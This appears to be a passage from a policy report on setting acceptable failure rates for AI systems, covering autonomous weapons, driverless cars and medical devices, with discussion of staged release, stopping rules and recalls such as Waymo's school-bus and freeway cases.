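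Annual reviews are a good idea for technology that changes this fast, but Gallego fears that a hurried rewrite could weaken testing. Liang adds that the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for its operational testing office by two-thirds. The Senate committee's bill would write the review process into law and give that office the added responsibility of checking that weapons work against adaptive enemies. It would also create a repository of failures and near misses. The House version is less specific, and neither bill had become law when Liang wrote.

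### What recent wars have shown

Armies have used AI heavily in Ukraine and Gaza, but no government has published how often its autonomous weapons attack the wrong target. The available figures measure other things. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Kateryna Bondar, CSIS, 2025) reports that autonomous navigation raised drones' success in hitting targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. That is a large military gain, since jamming often cuts drones off from their pilots. But these figures may count a strike on the wrong lorry as a success.

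The closest thing to an error rate for autonomous weapons is a figure for software that recommends targets to people. *'Lavender'* (2024), published by the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, quoted intelligence officers who said that a program had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that a check of a sample had found it wrong about 10% of the time. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

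If the officers' account is right, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. The 10% is the share of marked people who were wrongly marked, like the 18% for Patriot, so it doesn't measure how many real militants the program missed. It also doesn't include bystanders killed in strikes on correctly identified militants. Because people approved the strikes, the figure doesn't measure how a fully autonomous weapon would perform.

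### Dignity and responsibility

Many opponents of autonomous weapons would object even to a perfectly reliable one. Some believe that letting a machine decide to kill a person violates human dignity, because nobody has considered that person's life before ending it. This objection doesn't apply to systems that shoot down missiles, even unreliable ones.

Others worry that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a machine's unlawful attack, because the commander may not have foreseen it and the programmer may have followed every rule. The Pentagon official quoted by NOTUS answered that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command. A government can assign responsibility this way by law, but it may seem unfair to punish an operator for a fault he could not have known about. More reliable weapons would make such attacks rarer, but would not settle who is responsible when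 one occurs.

People can talk past each other when they don't separate these objections from concerns about reliability. Halving a weapon's error rate does not answer someone who objects that death by machine takes away a person's dignity. Someone who doesn't share that objection may still oppose a weapon because it hits ambulances too often.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

International talks on lethal autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. At their review conference in Geneva, which ended on November 21, 2026, they agreed to draft an instrument on these weapons in 2027 and 2028. Jurist reports that the 128 member states left open whether it will be legally binding.

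The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) describes the reluctant states as those that have the technology.

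Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, defended the outcome as a significant step after more than ten years of discussion. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to start negotiating binding rules immediately, and Stop Killer Robots said the mandate had been diluted.

The Red Cross has recommended since 2021 that states ban two kinds of autonomous weapon: those whose effects people cannot adequately predict and those designed to attack people. The ban on unpredictable weapons is mainly about reliability, and better engineering could in principle exempt a weapon from it. The ban on attacking people rests largely on ethics and would apply no matter how accurate the weapons became. For other autonomous weapons, the Red Cross wants limits on targets, area and duration.

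A treaty could set such limits more easily than a maximum failure rate, which governments could verify only by sharing test results that they now keep secret. But an inspector cannot tell by looking at a drone whether it will attack only tanks, and a software update could change its targets overnight.

Meanwhile, the United States is preparing to use more of these systems. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a new command for drones and other unmanned systems is supposed to begin operating by October 1, 2027. That is more than a year before the Geneva drafting mandate runs out.

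## How safe is safe enough

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons lets senior officials approve any failure rate they consider acceptable. Regulators of cars and medical devices also have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and they could choose from at least seven criteria.

| Criterion | Allow the system if |
|---|---|
| Safer than the average person | It causes a stated harm less often than people do on average in the same conditions |
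| As safe as a careful and competent person | It causes that harm no more often than skilled, sober and attentive people do |
| Fewer harms overall | Total harm is lower with the system than it would be without it |
| No unreasonable risk | None of the remaining risks is one that society would judge unacceptable |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Reducing the risk further would cost grossly more than the reduction is worth |
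| Fixed ceiling | Its failure rate is below a stated number |
| Precaution | Its developer has shown in advance that very large, irreversible harm is sufficiently unlikely |

### Comparisons with people

If a machine kills fewer people than the drivers or surgeons it replaces, banning it leads to more deaths. This is the argument for requiring only that a machine be safer than the average person. But the average driving record includes drunk, exhausted and reckless drivers. Suppose they do a tenth of all driving and crash ten times as often per mile as everyone else. A driverless car that crashed 10% less than the average would still crash 71% more than the other drivers. It would make the roads safer if it replaced drivers at random, but more dangerous if it replaced only the careful ones.

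Standards can also slip when each comparison allows a margin. The Swedish mammography trial would have accepted up to 20% more interval cancers as "no worse". If a hospital allowed that margin for each of three software updates, and compared each version only with the one before, it could end up with 73% more interval cancers than it started with.

Britain has chosen a stricter comparison. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government must write a statement of safety principles aimed at making driverless cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and British roads safer with them than without them. The official text of the Act lists this section as not yet in force. The government can't authorise any vehicle under the Act until both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement. The Department for Transport published a draft on June 17, 2026, in the consultation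 *Automated vehicles* (2026). BIBA (2026), which represents insurance brokers, reports that the consultation was due to close on September 9 and that the final version should go to Parliament in 2027.

The Act would allow a standard higher than careful human driving, but the draft requires only an equivalent one. The department argues that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, and that a stricter rule would delay the benefits. A draft UN regulation, expected to take effect in early 2027 if countries adopt it, uses much the same wording. The industry group ITS UK supports the British draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026).

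The phrase "careful and competent" excludes drunk and distracted drivers from the comparison, but it is vague. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes workshops where some people took the phrase to mean the best 5% of drivers, while one thought half of all drivers qualified. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete standard, a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

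The British draft sets no maximum crash rate. Its ten principles are mostly about behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The department considered a numerical target but expects British trials to be too small to show whether cars meet one. It assumes that if each car behaves like a careful driver, the fleet will be as safe as careful drivers. This may not hold for failures that the whole fleet shares.

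The Act's other aim, safer roads overall, depends on how far people travel as well as on crash rates per mile. Suppose driverless taxis are 20% safer per mile than human drivers, but so cheap that people travel 30% further. Road deaths would rise by 4%. They would rise more if the extra passengers came from buses and trains, which are much safer than cars, as Koopman and Widen (2024) point out in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*. This aim suits a government, which is responsible for the whole road network, better than a company, which cannot control how far people travel.

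### Limits that don't depend on an average

Car industry standards define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. In ISO 26262, a risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context "according to valid societal moral concepts". This definition can cover dangers that don't show up in an average crash rate, such as a car that rarely crashes but sometimes drives through red lights. But it is nearly circular, because somebody still has to decide what society accepts. Koopman and Widen note that UL 4600 leaves that decision to whoever writes the safety case, usually the developer.

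European and UN rules for approving automated vehicles use the same definition but take human driving as the baseline. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds that only the European rules tie that baseline to the car's operational design domain. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) proposes separate limits for total risk and for the risk in particular scenarios. With both kinds of limit, a good record on motorways could not make up for a bad one at school crossings.

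In the United States, NHTSA mostly looks for a defect that explains a pattern of crashes. Koopman gives an example of what this approach could miss in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* If every car in a city drove like an average 18-year-old, the roads might become much more dangerous, but there might be no specific fault to fix with a recall.

British safety law often requires companies to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. They have to keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth, even if their product is already safer than its competitors. Suppose a car drives 200,000 miles in its lifetime. At the 2025 American death rate, it would be responsible for 0.0022 deaths on average. If a life is valued at $10 million, a sensor that prevents a tenth of those deaths is worth $2,200 per car, so a company should fit it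 if it costs $500. If the car were already ten times safer, the sensor would be worth only $220. The $500 cost would then exceed the benefit, but probably not grossly, so the law might still require the sensor.

To make this calculation, engineers need to know how often each part fails, which is the main reason Ashmore wants them to measure software reliability. The criterion also needs an upper limit on risk, because without one a very dangerous machine passes if nobody can afford to make it safer.

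A fixed ceiling, such as aviation's one in a billion per flight hour, provides that limit. Engineers can design for it, and a company can't weaken it by choosing a flattering comparison. The break-even probability is one way to choose the number. But a ceiling can do harm if it rules out a system that is safer than the alternative. Suppose a government bans surgical robots that make more than one fatal error in 100,000 operations. If a robot makes one in 10,000 and the local surgeons make one in 1,000, the ban causes nine more deaths in every 10,000 operations.

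The precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on the developer, because some mistakes, such as starting a war, are too large to learn from. The principle would forbid almost everything if it were applied to every irreversible harm, since all deaths are irreversible, including those that happen while people wait for a better system. It makes most sense where the possible harm is far larger than the harm from waiting and nobody can credibly bound its probability, as with automatic nuclear launch.

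### The cost of waiting for better cars

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves estimated how many people would die if governments waited for nearly perfect autonomous cars. They compared releasing the cars when they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of their scenarios.

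| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release, compared with the average driver | 10% safer | Nearly perfect |
| Later improvement | About 90% safer by 2035 | Little left to make |
| Time to reach 80% of American driving | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The researchers ran 500 scenarios, and early release saved more lives in the long run in all of them.

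A simplified calculation shows that most of the benefit of early release comes from having many cars already on the road when they become very safe. The assumptions are that 40,000 people a year would die without the cars, that the cars' share of driving grows steadily to 80% and stays there, and that the early cars improve steadily until 2035. Early release then saves about 840,000 lives by 2070 and late release about 430,000, a ratio close to RAND's. Only about 57,000 of the 840,000 are saved before 2035, while the cars are still improving.

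The result therefore depends on people buying cars that are barely safer than human drivers, and on those cars improving quickly because the public uses them. Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that users supply their own assumptions about how fast the cars spread and improve, so the model does not predict either.

Autonomous cars may be able to learn without mass release. Suppose developers had used simulation and small fleets to make them 90% safer than human drivers by 2035, and had put them on sale then. In the simplified calculation, this would save about 580,000 lives, so waiting would lead to about 260,000 additional deaths instead of 410,000. Waymo's safety record suggests that something like this is possible, since the company built it with taxis in a few metropolitan areas, without anyone selling millions of cars that were only 10%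 safer than human drivers.

Another objection is that early failures could turn the public against the technology. Kalra acknowledged this risk, and thought driverless cars should probably be released when their safety is somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. On RAND's figures, early release would be the worse choice only if there were more than a 47% chance of a backlash that stopped all driverless cars until after 2070. An estimate that high seems too pessimistic. After the Cruise crash in 2023, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, but Waymo went on to expand.

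Kalra's spouse was president of a driverless vehicle company when RAND published the report, and RAND states that he had no influence on it. People still argue that regulations which slow the cars' spread are in effect killing people, though Zipper (2026) is sceptical of this in a Bloomberg article. RAND's calculation is a good reason not to wait for perfection, but a much weaker reason to accept a car that is only 10% better than average, especially if a better one is a few years away.

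### Fewer deaths, but different people

A system can save lives overall and still kill people who were previously safe. Suppose 100 people a year die on the roads of a city of one million, 98 of them in cars and two on the pavement. A new driverless car avoids most collisions by swerving, sometimes onto the pavement. If it replaced all the city's existing cars, ten people in cars and 40 on the pavement would die each year. Total deaths would halve, but deaths on the pavement would rise twentyfold.

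| Criterion | Would the swerving car pass? |
|---|---|
| Safer than the average person | Yes |
| As safe as a careful and competent person | No, because a careful driver would not swerve into pedestrians |
| Fewer harms overall | Yes, unless people travel more than twice as far |
| No unreasonable risk | Probably not, because the pavement deaths have one obvious cause |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Only if engineers have no practical way to prevent the pavement deaths |
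| Fixed ceiling | Depends on whether the ceiling covers all deaths together or each group separately |
| Precaution | Unclear, because people die whether or not the city allows it |

Koopman imagines a more extreme case, in which American road deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000 a year but every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. He doubts that the public would accept this, and thinks a car should have to meet several conditions at once rather than be judged by a single score. It should cause no more harm overall than human drivers, put no group of road users at substantially greater risk, have no unresolved defects and obey the rules of the road. Doing very well on one condition could not make up for failing another.

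The British draft has a similar principle, that driverless cars should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group. It leaves out the hard part, which is defining "disproportionate".

Whether the people at risk would agree depends partly on who they are. If walking and riding were spread evenly among the imaginary city's residents, each resident's chance of dying on the roads would fall from one in 10,000 a year to one in 20,000. Most people might accept that, even though walking would become more dangerous. But someone who never rides in a car would see their risk rise from one in 500,000 to one in 25,000 and get nothing in return. Passengers choose to ride, but pedestrians can avoid the added risk only by staying indoors or persuading the city to ban the cars.

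The available alternatives matter even more. Suppose engineers can make the same car brake without swerving, and 58 people in cars and two on the pavement would then die each year. That is ten more deaths than with the swerving car, but neither group is worse off than before. The braking car seems the better choice because nobody on the pavement agreed to die in a passenger's place, though a city that counted only deaths would choose the swerving car. If the braking version were impossible, the city would have to choose between 100 deaths a year with a ban and 50 without one, and a ban would be much harder to defend.

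Real driverless cars do not seem to have shifted risk in this way. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is larger for pedestrians than for road users in general. Other burdens may fall unevenly. Koopman and Widen report that 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents San Francisco's fire department recorded happened around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district. They note that it is one of the busiest areas for emergency calls, so the count doesn't prove the cars behaved worse there.

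In medicine, the patient usually takes the risk and gets the benefit, so consent can justify more risk. A patient may reasonably accept a surgical robot with a short track record if the alternative is a year's wait, provided somebody explains how short the record is. An army cannot ask the civilians near an autonomous weapon's target for consent, and those civilians often get none of the benefit.

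### Whether people demand more of machines

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked Americans how safe a ride would have to be before they would take it. In the first of three studies, half of the 1,745 people analysed answered questions about a driverless car and half about a human ride-hailing driver. Only 11% would ride in a driverless car that was 10% safer than the average driver.

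People also wanted human drivers to be far better than average, so much of that reluctance was not specific to machines. They were more willing to ride with a human than with an equally safe machine when the driver was 75% or 90% safer than average, but the study found no clear difference at 10% or 50%.

People's opinions of their own driving partly explained the demand. The median respondent thought 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. Most people can be safer than average, because a few dangerous drivers raise the average accident rate. In the earlier example of reckless drivers, everyone else is 47% safer than average. But that is less than 66%, and respondents also overrated themselves in a second survey that asked how they ranked among other drivers.

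British surveys show a similar pattern. Suraci, in *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, reports a survey of 1,000 people in December 2024.

| Safety compared with a careful and competent driver | Share willing to use the driverless car |
|---|---|
| Slightly less safe | 3.7% |
| As safe | 36.8% |
| Slightly safer | 56.5% |
| Much safer | About 75% |

The British government's proposed standard would therefore leave most people unwilling to ride, at least at first. But attitudes can change. Before the Department for Transport's workshops, 37.9% of participants thought "careful and competent" was a reasonable benchmark for driverless cars, and 72.6% thought so afterwards. Fewer than 90 people answered each time, and in between they discussed the subject with experts, which most passengers will never do. Some participants still expected the cars to make no mistakes.

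It can be rational to ask more of a machine than of a human driver. A passenger cannot take over, a shared fault can affect thousands of cars, and a sober driver may gain nothing from a car that is slightly better than average. But surveys are a poor guide to the size of the risk. Suraci's respondents guessed on average that 11,402 people were killed or seriously injured on British roads in 2023, when the official figure was 29,711. Regulators should probably give public opinion more weight on who may be put at risk than on what failure rate is acceptable. People who distrust driverless taxis can decline to ride in them, so their reluctance alone is not a good reason to ban the taxis for everyone else.

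### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the broadest law on the subject, but it covers only some of the systems that can kill. It treats AI as high-risk in two main situations. One is when the AI is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside body's approval, as many medical devices do. The other is when the Act lists its use, as it does for sorting emergency patients by urgency and managing road traffic.

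Under the Act, the developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, use suitable data, keep technical records and tell customers how accurate it is. The system must also allow effective human oversight, and the Act names automation bias as something supervisors should be aware of. The remaining risk must be "acceptable". The Act sets no maximum failure rate. Instead, it combines the idea of unreasonable risk with a duty to reduce risks as far as is technically feasible.

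These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026 for the listed uses and from August 2, 2027 for regulated products. The postponement that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 moves those dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. A hospital that buys a diagnostic program before then has to rely mainly on existing medical device law.

Driverless cars come under separate vehicle approval rules, and the EU is supposed to take the requirements of its AI Act into account when it updates those rules. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A developer that sells the same image-recognition program to an army and a police force may therefore have to meet the Act's requirements only for the police version, although the army's version could kill far more people.

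### Grounds for refusal

No single criterion works in every case, but together they give a regulator, hospital or army good grounds to refuse a proposed use. Any one of these should be enough:

1. **No test it could fail.** The developer has not said in advance which failures count, in what conditions, and what rate or comparison the system must meet.
2. **Worse than the available alternative.** The system is more dangerous than the careful and competent people who could realistically do the job. If no such people are available, the comparison should be with what would happen without the system.
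3. **More harm overall.** The system would increase total harm once extra use, lost alternatives and effects on bystanders are included.
4. **Risk moved onto others.** An identifiable group would face substantially more danger without agreeing to it, and a workable alternative would avoid this.
5. **A known danger left in place.** The developer has found a pattern of serious failures and not fixed it, or has left out a safeguard that costs little compared with the harm it would prevent.
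6. **Safety that depends on people who can't provide it.** The safety case relies on supervisors who have too little time to act, or on an organisation that does not follow its own procedures.
7. **Catastrophe without a credible bound.** A failure could cause very large, irreversible harm before anyone could stop it, and the evidence cannot show that this is sufficiently unlikely.

Uncertainty about ordinary failures is deliberately left off the list. If each failure would do limited harm and people could stop the system quickly, a small trial is often the best way to find out how safe it is. Refusing the trial because the failure rate is unknown would prevent anyone from measuring it.

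Most refusals should apply to the proposed use, not the technology. A developer might respond to a refusal by adding a sensor, hiring more supervisors or limiting a taxi to slower streets, and the regulator should then assess the new proposal afresh. A refusal based on the risk of catastrophe is much harder to answer, because even a small trial of a system that could start a war carries that risk.

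## Staged release, monitoring and withdrawal

Sometimes a company can only find out how often a system fails in service by putting it into service. No simulation includes every layout of roadworks, and doctors will use a prescribing program for patients its designers never imagined. The company can collect this evidence responsibly by starting with a few copies in easy conditions and expanding only when the results justify it. This is acceptable if each likely failure does limited harm, somebody will notice it, the company can stop the system before many more failures occur, and there is no safer way to get the same evidence. For example, a company shouldn't test a car on a public street if it could learn the same thing on a test track.

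### How a staged release works

Before each stage, the company works out u, the highest failure rate that is still plausible. It then caps the exposure (miles, patients or uses) at H/u, so that even at that rate, the expected harm stays within an agreed limit of H failures.

Suppose tests before launch show that a new driverless taxi has at most 30 injury crashes per million miles, and a city will accept six expected injury crashes per stage in the worst case. The first stage can then last 200,000 miles. The table shows how the service could grow if nobody got hurt, based on the rule of three applied to all the miles driven so far.

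| Stage | Highest plausible rate at the start, per million miles | Miles allowed | Highest plausible rate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 200,000 | 15 |
| 2 | 15 | 400,000 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.2 million | 1.7 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 3.6 million | 0.6 |

A car as good as Waymo's would still have about a 70% chance of at least one injury crash in the first three stages. One such crash would cut stage 4 from 3.6 million miles to about 2.3 million.

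The limit of six injury crashes can't be much lower if injury crashes are the only evidence. After a first stage without an injury crash, the highest plausible rate is 3u/H, which is lower than u only if H is more than three. A city that will not risk three injury crashes has to learn from milder events, such as scrapes and emergency stops, or keep a safety driver in each car for longer.

The city should cap the number of cars as well as the miles. If each car drives 200 miles a day, 500 cars would finish the first stage in two days, and a shared fault could affect all 500 at once. Twenty cars would take 50 days, which would also give engineers time to study each incident.

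Before moving to the next stage, the cars should have completed the required miles without too many crashes and driven in rain, darkness and whatever other conditions the next stage will contain. Engineers should also be able to explain every serious incident. It helps to change one thing at a time, because a company that adds freeways, a second city and new software in the same month will struggle to tell which of them caused a rise in crashes. According to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, Waymo expands in steps, from closed courses to phased testing on public roads.

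### How many crashes should stop a trial

Suppose a city allows a trial of one million miles on streets where human drivers would have two injury crashes over that distance. It decides beforehand to halt the trial if injury crashes reach a fixed number. The table gives the chance of a halt for three cars, calculated from the Poisson distribution, which describes how much counts of rare, independent events vary by luck.

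| Halt at | Car with a third of the human rate | Car with the human rate | Car with three times the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3rd crash | 3% | 32% | 94% |
| 4th crash | 0.5% | 14% | 85% |
| 5th crash | Under 0.1% | 5% | 71% |
| 6th crash | Under 0.1% | 2% | 55% |

Halting the trial at the third injury crash seems best. This rule would halt the trial about a third of the time if the cars were only as safe as human drivers, but an unnecessary halt means a few weeks of investigation, whereas missing a necessary one could put thousands of dangerous cars on the road. The rule also limits the harm from the trial to three injury crashes, plus any that happen before the company gets its cars off the road.

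The city has to fix in advance the number of crashes that will halt the trial, because almost every crash has an explanation. If the company could persuade the city to disregard half the crashes as bad luck or somebody else's fault, the chance of stopping the most dangerous car would fall from 94% to 58%. Some events, such as a car driving on after hitting someone, should halt the trial the first time they happen.

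### The school-bus recall

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained why some of its cars stopped for a bus and then drove past it. Its software had a feature that moved cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. An update in August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior, and it wrongly classified some cars as blocking the school bus.

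Waymo recorded the first known violation on September 22, identified the cause in October and installed a fix in all the affected cars between November 5 and 17. In December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions. NHTSA estimated that the fleet drove about two million miles a week that autumn, which comes to roughly 16 million miles between the first known violation and the end of the repair.

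Austin's school district documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses, including one in which the car drove on while a student was crossing. The district asked Waymo to stop driving when children usually travel to and from school. Waymo refused because it believed its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Agreeing would have been a sensible use of staged release, since pausing service for a few hours a day would have removed most of the danger.

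The pause could have been short in cities where the cars kept running. Twelve citations in about 50 days is roughly one every four days. By the rule of three, about 13 days of normal school traffic without a citation would show that the rate had fallen, and 125 such days would show that it had fallen by at least 90%.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether Waymo's software fix for school bus violations had worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo completed the fix (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has had no citations since March (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026).

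The violations continued after November 2025, but the fix may still have helped. The repair was finished only eight weeks after the first known violation, and almost a year has passed since then. If there were ten violations in those eight weeks and 15 in the next 30 weeks of school, 60% would have come after the fix even though the weekly rate fell by 60%. NHTSA could settle whether the fix helped by comparing violations with the number of stopped school buses the cars met.

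The later violations may also have other causes. In one Austin case, a remote worker wrongly told the car that the bus had no active signals, so correcting the priority-vehicle feature would not have prevented the violation. The NTSB found that five other vehicles passed the same bus, so human drivers did poorly there too.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo restricted its freeway driving in April 2026 after six cars drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. After it relaxed the restrictions, seven cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began installing new software on June 16 and began resuming freeway service on June 25, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 more incidents in closed lanes between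 October 1 and November 9.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, starting November 11. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the department cited repeated entries into construction zones despite the corrections made after May. Waymo suspended driverless freeway trips in its other cities too. On November 19 it filed a recall over the closed-lane problem, for which it had no permanent fix.

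Waymo filed another recall that day, about junctions where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. One of its cars had followed an officer's directions, then had a collision after something briefly blocked its view of him. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo had completed the update for this recall on November 6. Each recall covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles.

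The freeway ban is a good example of partial withdrawal, because service continues on surface streets, where Waymo has a strong crash record. Nobody had reported an injury or collision in the closed lanes, but a car driving at speed among construction workers could easily kill someone, so waiting for an injury would have been a poor stopping rule. Waymo had responded similarly to a fault that let cars drive into floodwater. According to NHTSA, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy.

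The conditions for lifting the ban are less satisfactory. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department wants proof that the cars can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, but gives no figure for how reliable they must be. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists in the cars. The state could, for example, require the cars to handle 300 varied closures in a row without a mistake, which would show with 95% confidence that they get fewer than one in 100 wrong.

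Gradual expansion did not prevent the problem. Paoletto reports that Waymo's cars had driven on California freeways for years before the company offered public rides there in November 2025. The mistakes came in groups, with five cars on one day in Phoenix and seven on one day in the Bay Area. If the cars in each group arrived minutes apart, automatically closing that stretch of road to the fleet after the first mistake might have kept most of the others out.

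### Cruise's suspension

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023, three weeks after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. The Department of Motor Vehicles judged the cars unsafe and said that Cruise had first shown it a video that ended before the dragging began. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video.

One crash was enough to justify halting Cruise's cars. The car failed to recognise that a person was underneath it and then pulled over, a manoeuvre meant to make the scene safer. Other cars with the same software could have done the same, so waiting for three such crashes would have put two more people at risk and added very little information.

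The dispute over the video matters for every other stopping rule, because regulators usually learn about failures from the company. A company that hides one crash in three can keep a dangerous trial running. Regulators should therefore halt a trial when the company withholds evidence, even if the crash itself would not have justified a halt.

### What American crash reports leave out

A regulator cannot apply a limit of three injury crashes per million miles without knowing the mileage, and federal rules do not require companies to report it. For 2021 to 2024, IIHS counted 50 Cruise crashes and ten Zoox crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police, but it could not calculate a crash rate for either company.

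If a company's crashes rise from 4 a year to 12, its cars may have become three times as dangerous per mile, or they may have driven three times as far at the same crash rate, or ten times as far and become much safer. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that raw counts also depend on how readily people report incidents. It recommends estimating trends in harm and exposure separately, and drawing no conclusion when the data cannot support one.

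Regulators need to watch the total as well as the rate, especially when a fleet is growing fast. Claims Journal links to reports that Waymo plans to increase its fleet fivefold, to 20,000 cars.

IIHS wants a better federal data system because the present one cannot support continuous monitoring of a large expansion. Its researchers had to remove hundreds of redundant records before making comparisons. IIHS does not set out a detailed remedy, but an obvious one would be to require every company to report its monthly mileage by city and software version, with driverless miles separated from supervised ones.

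### Recalls of medical devices

Medical regulators often authorise AI devices with little clinical evidence and then rely on monitoring to find problems. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Forty-three were recalled, half of them within 458 days of authorisation.

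| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The simple comparison suggests that devices without a reported study are nearly three times as likely to have a recall. After adjustment for other differences between the devices, their estimated risk of recall at any given time was only 39% higher, with a plausible range from 16% lower to 252% higher. Devices that combined software with hardware were recalled more often than standalone software (12.1% against 2.1%), so some of the recalls may have had little to do with AI.

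The study also counts devices without accounting for how much each one is used. A program used in 1,000 hospitals has more chances to reveal a fault than a program used in only three, and a careful maker may recall a product that a careless one would leave on sale. The results are a reason to ask for clinical studies before wide release, but they don't show how much safer such studies make a device.

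Monitoring seems to miss many problems. Ren and colleagues searched American adverse event reports and safety notices from 18 European countries, and found no reported problem for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Among the recalled devices with reports, the most common problem was people using the device in ways its maker did not expect. A hospital could look for this by observing how staff use a new program in its first few weeks.

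### Where staging fails

A staged release cannot supply the missing evidence of reliability when the first failure may be a catastrophe. To rule out the highest plausible failure rate by counting failures, engineers have to run the first stage long enough that about three failures would be expected if that rate were true. A city might accept that risk for minor injuries, but no government could accept it for accidental nuclear launches. Counting false alarms and other near misses helps only if engineers know how often these lead to actual failures.

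Staging also fails when staff don't notice errors. Suppose a diagnostic program would make six serious errors on average during a trial, and the hospital will halt the trial at the third error noticed. If staff notice every error, the chance of a halt is 94%, but if they notice only one in ten, it is about 2%. Doctors can find more of the errors by checking a random sample of results, as in Utah's phased review of AI prescriptions. If harm takes two years to appear, as it can with a missed cancer, each stage may have to last at least that long.

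Finally, a stopping rule is useless if nobody can withdraw the system. Waymo owns its cars and can update the whole fleet within weeks, or keep it off freeways immediately. An army cannot recall an autonomous drone that has lost contact, or one that the enemy has captured and copied. Two of the six implanted devices in Ren and colleagues' study had a recall, and a fault that software cannot correct may require another operation. A hospital can gradually lose the ability to withdraw a program by dismissing the staff who used to do the program's work. It should keep enough of them in regular practice to take over as soon as it switches the program off.
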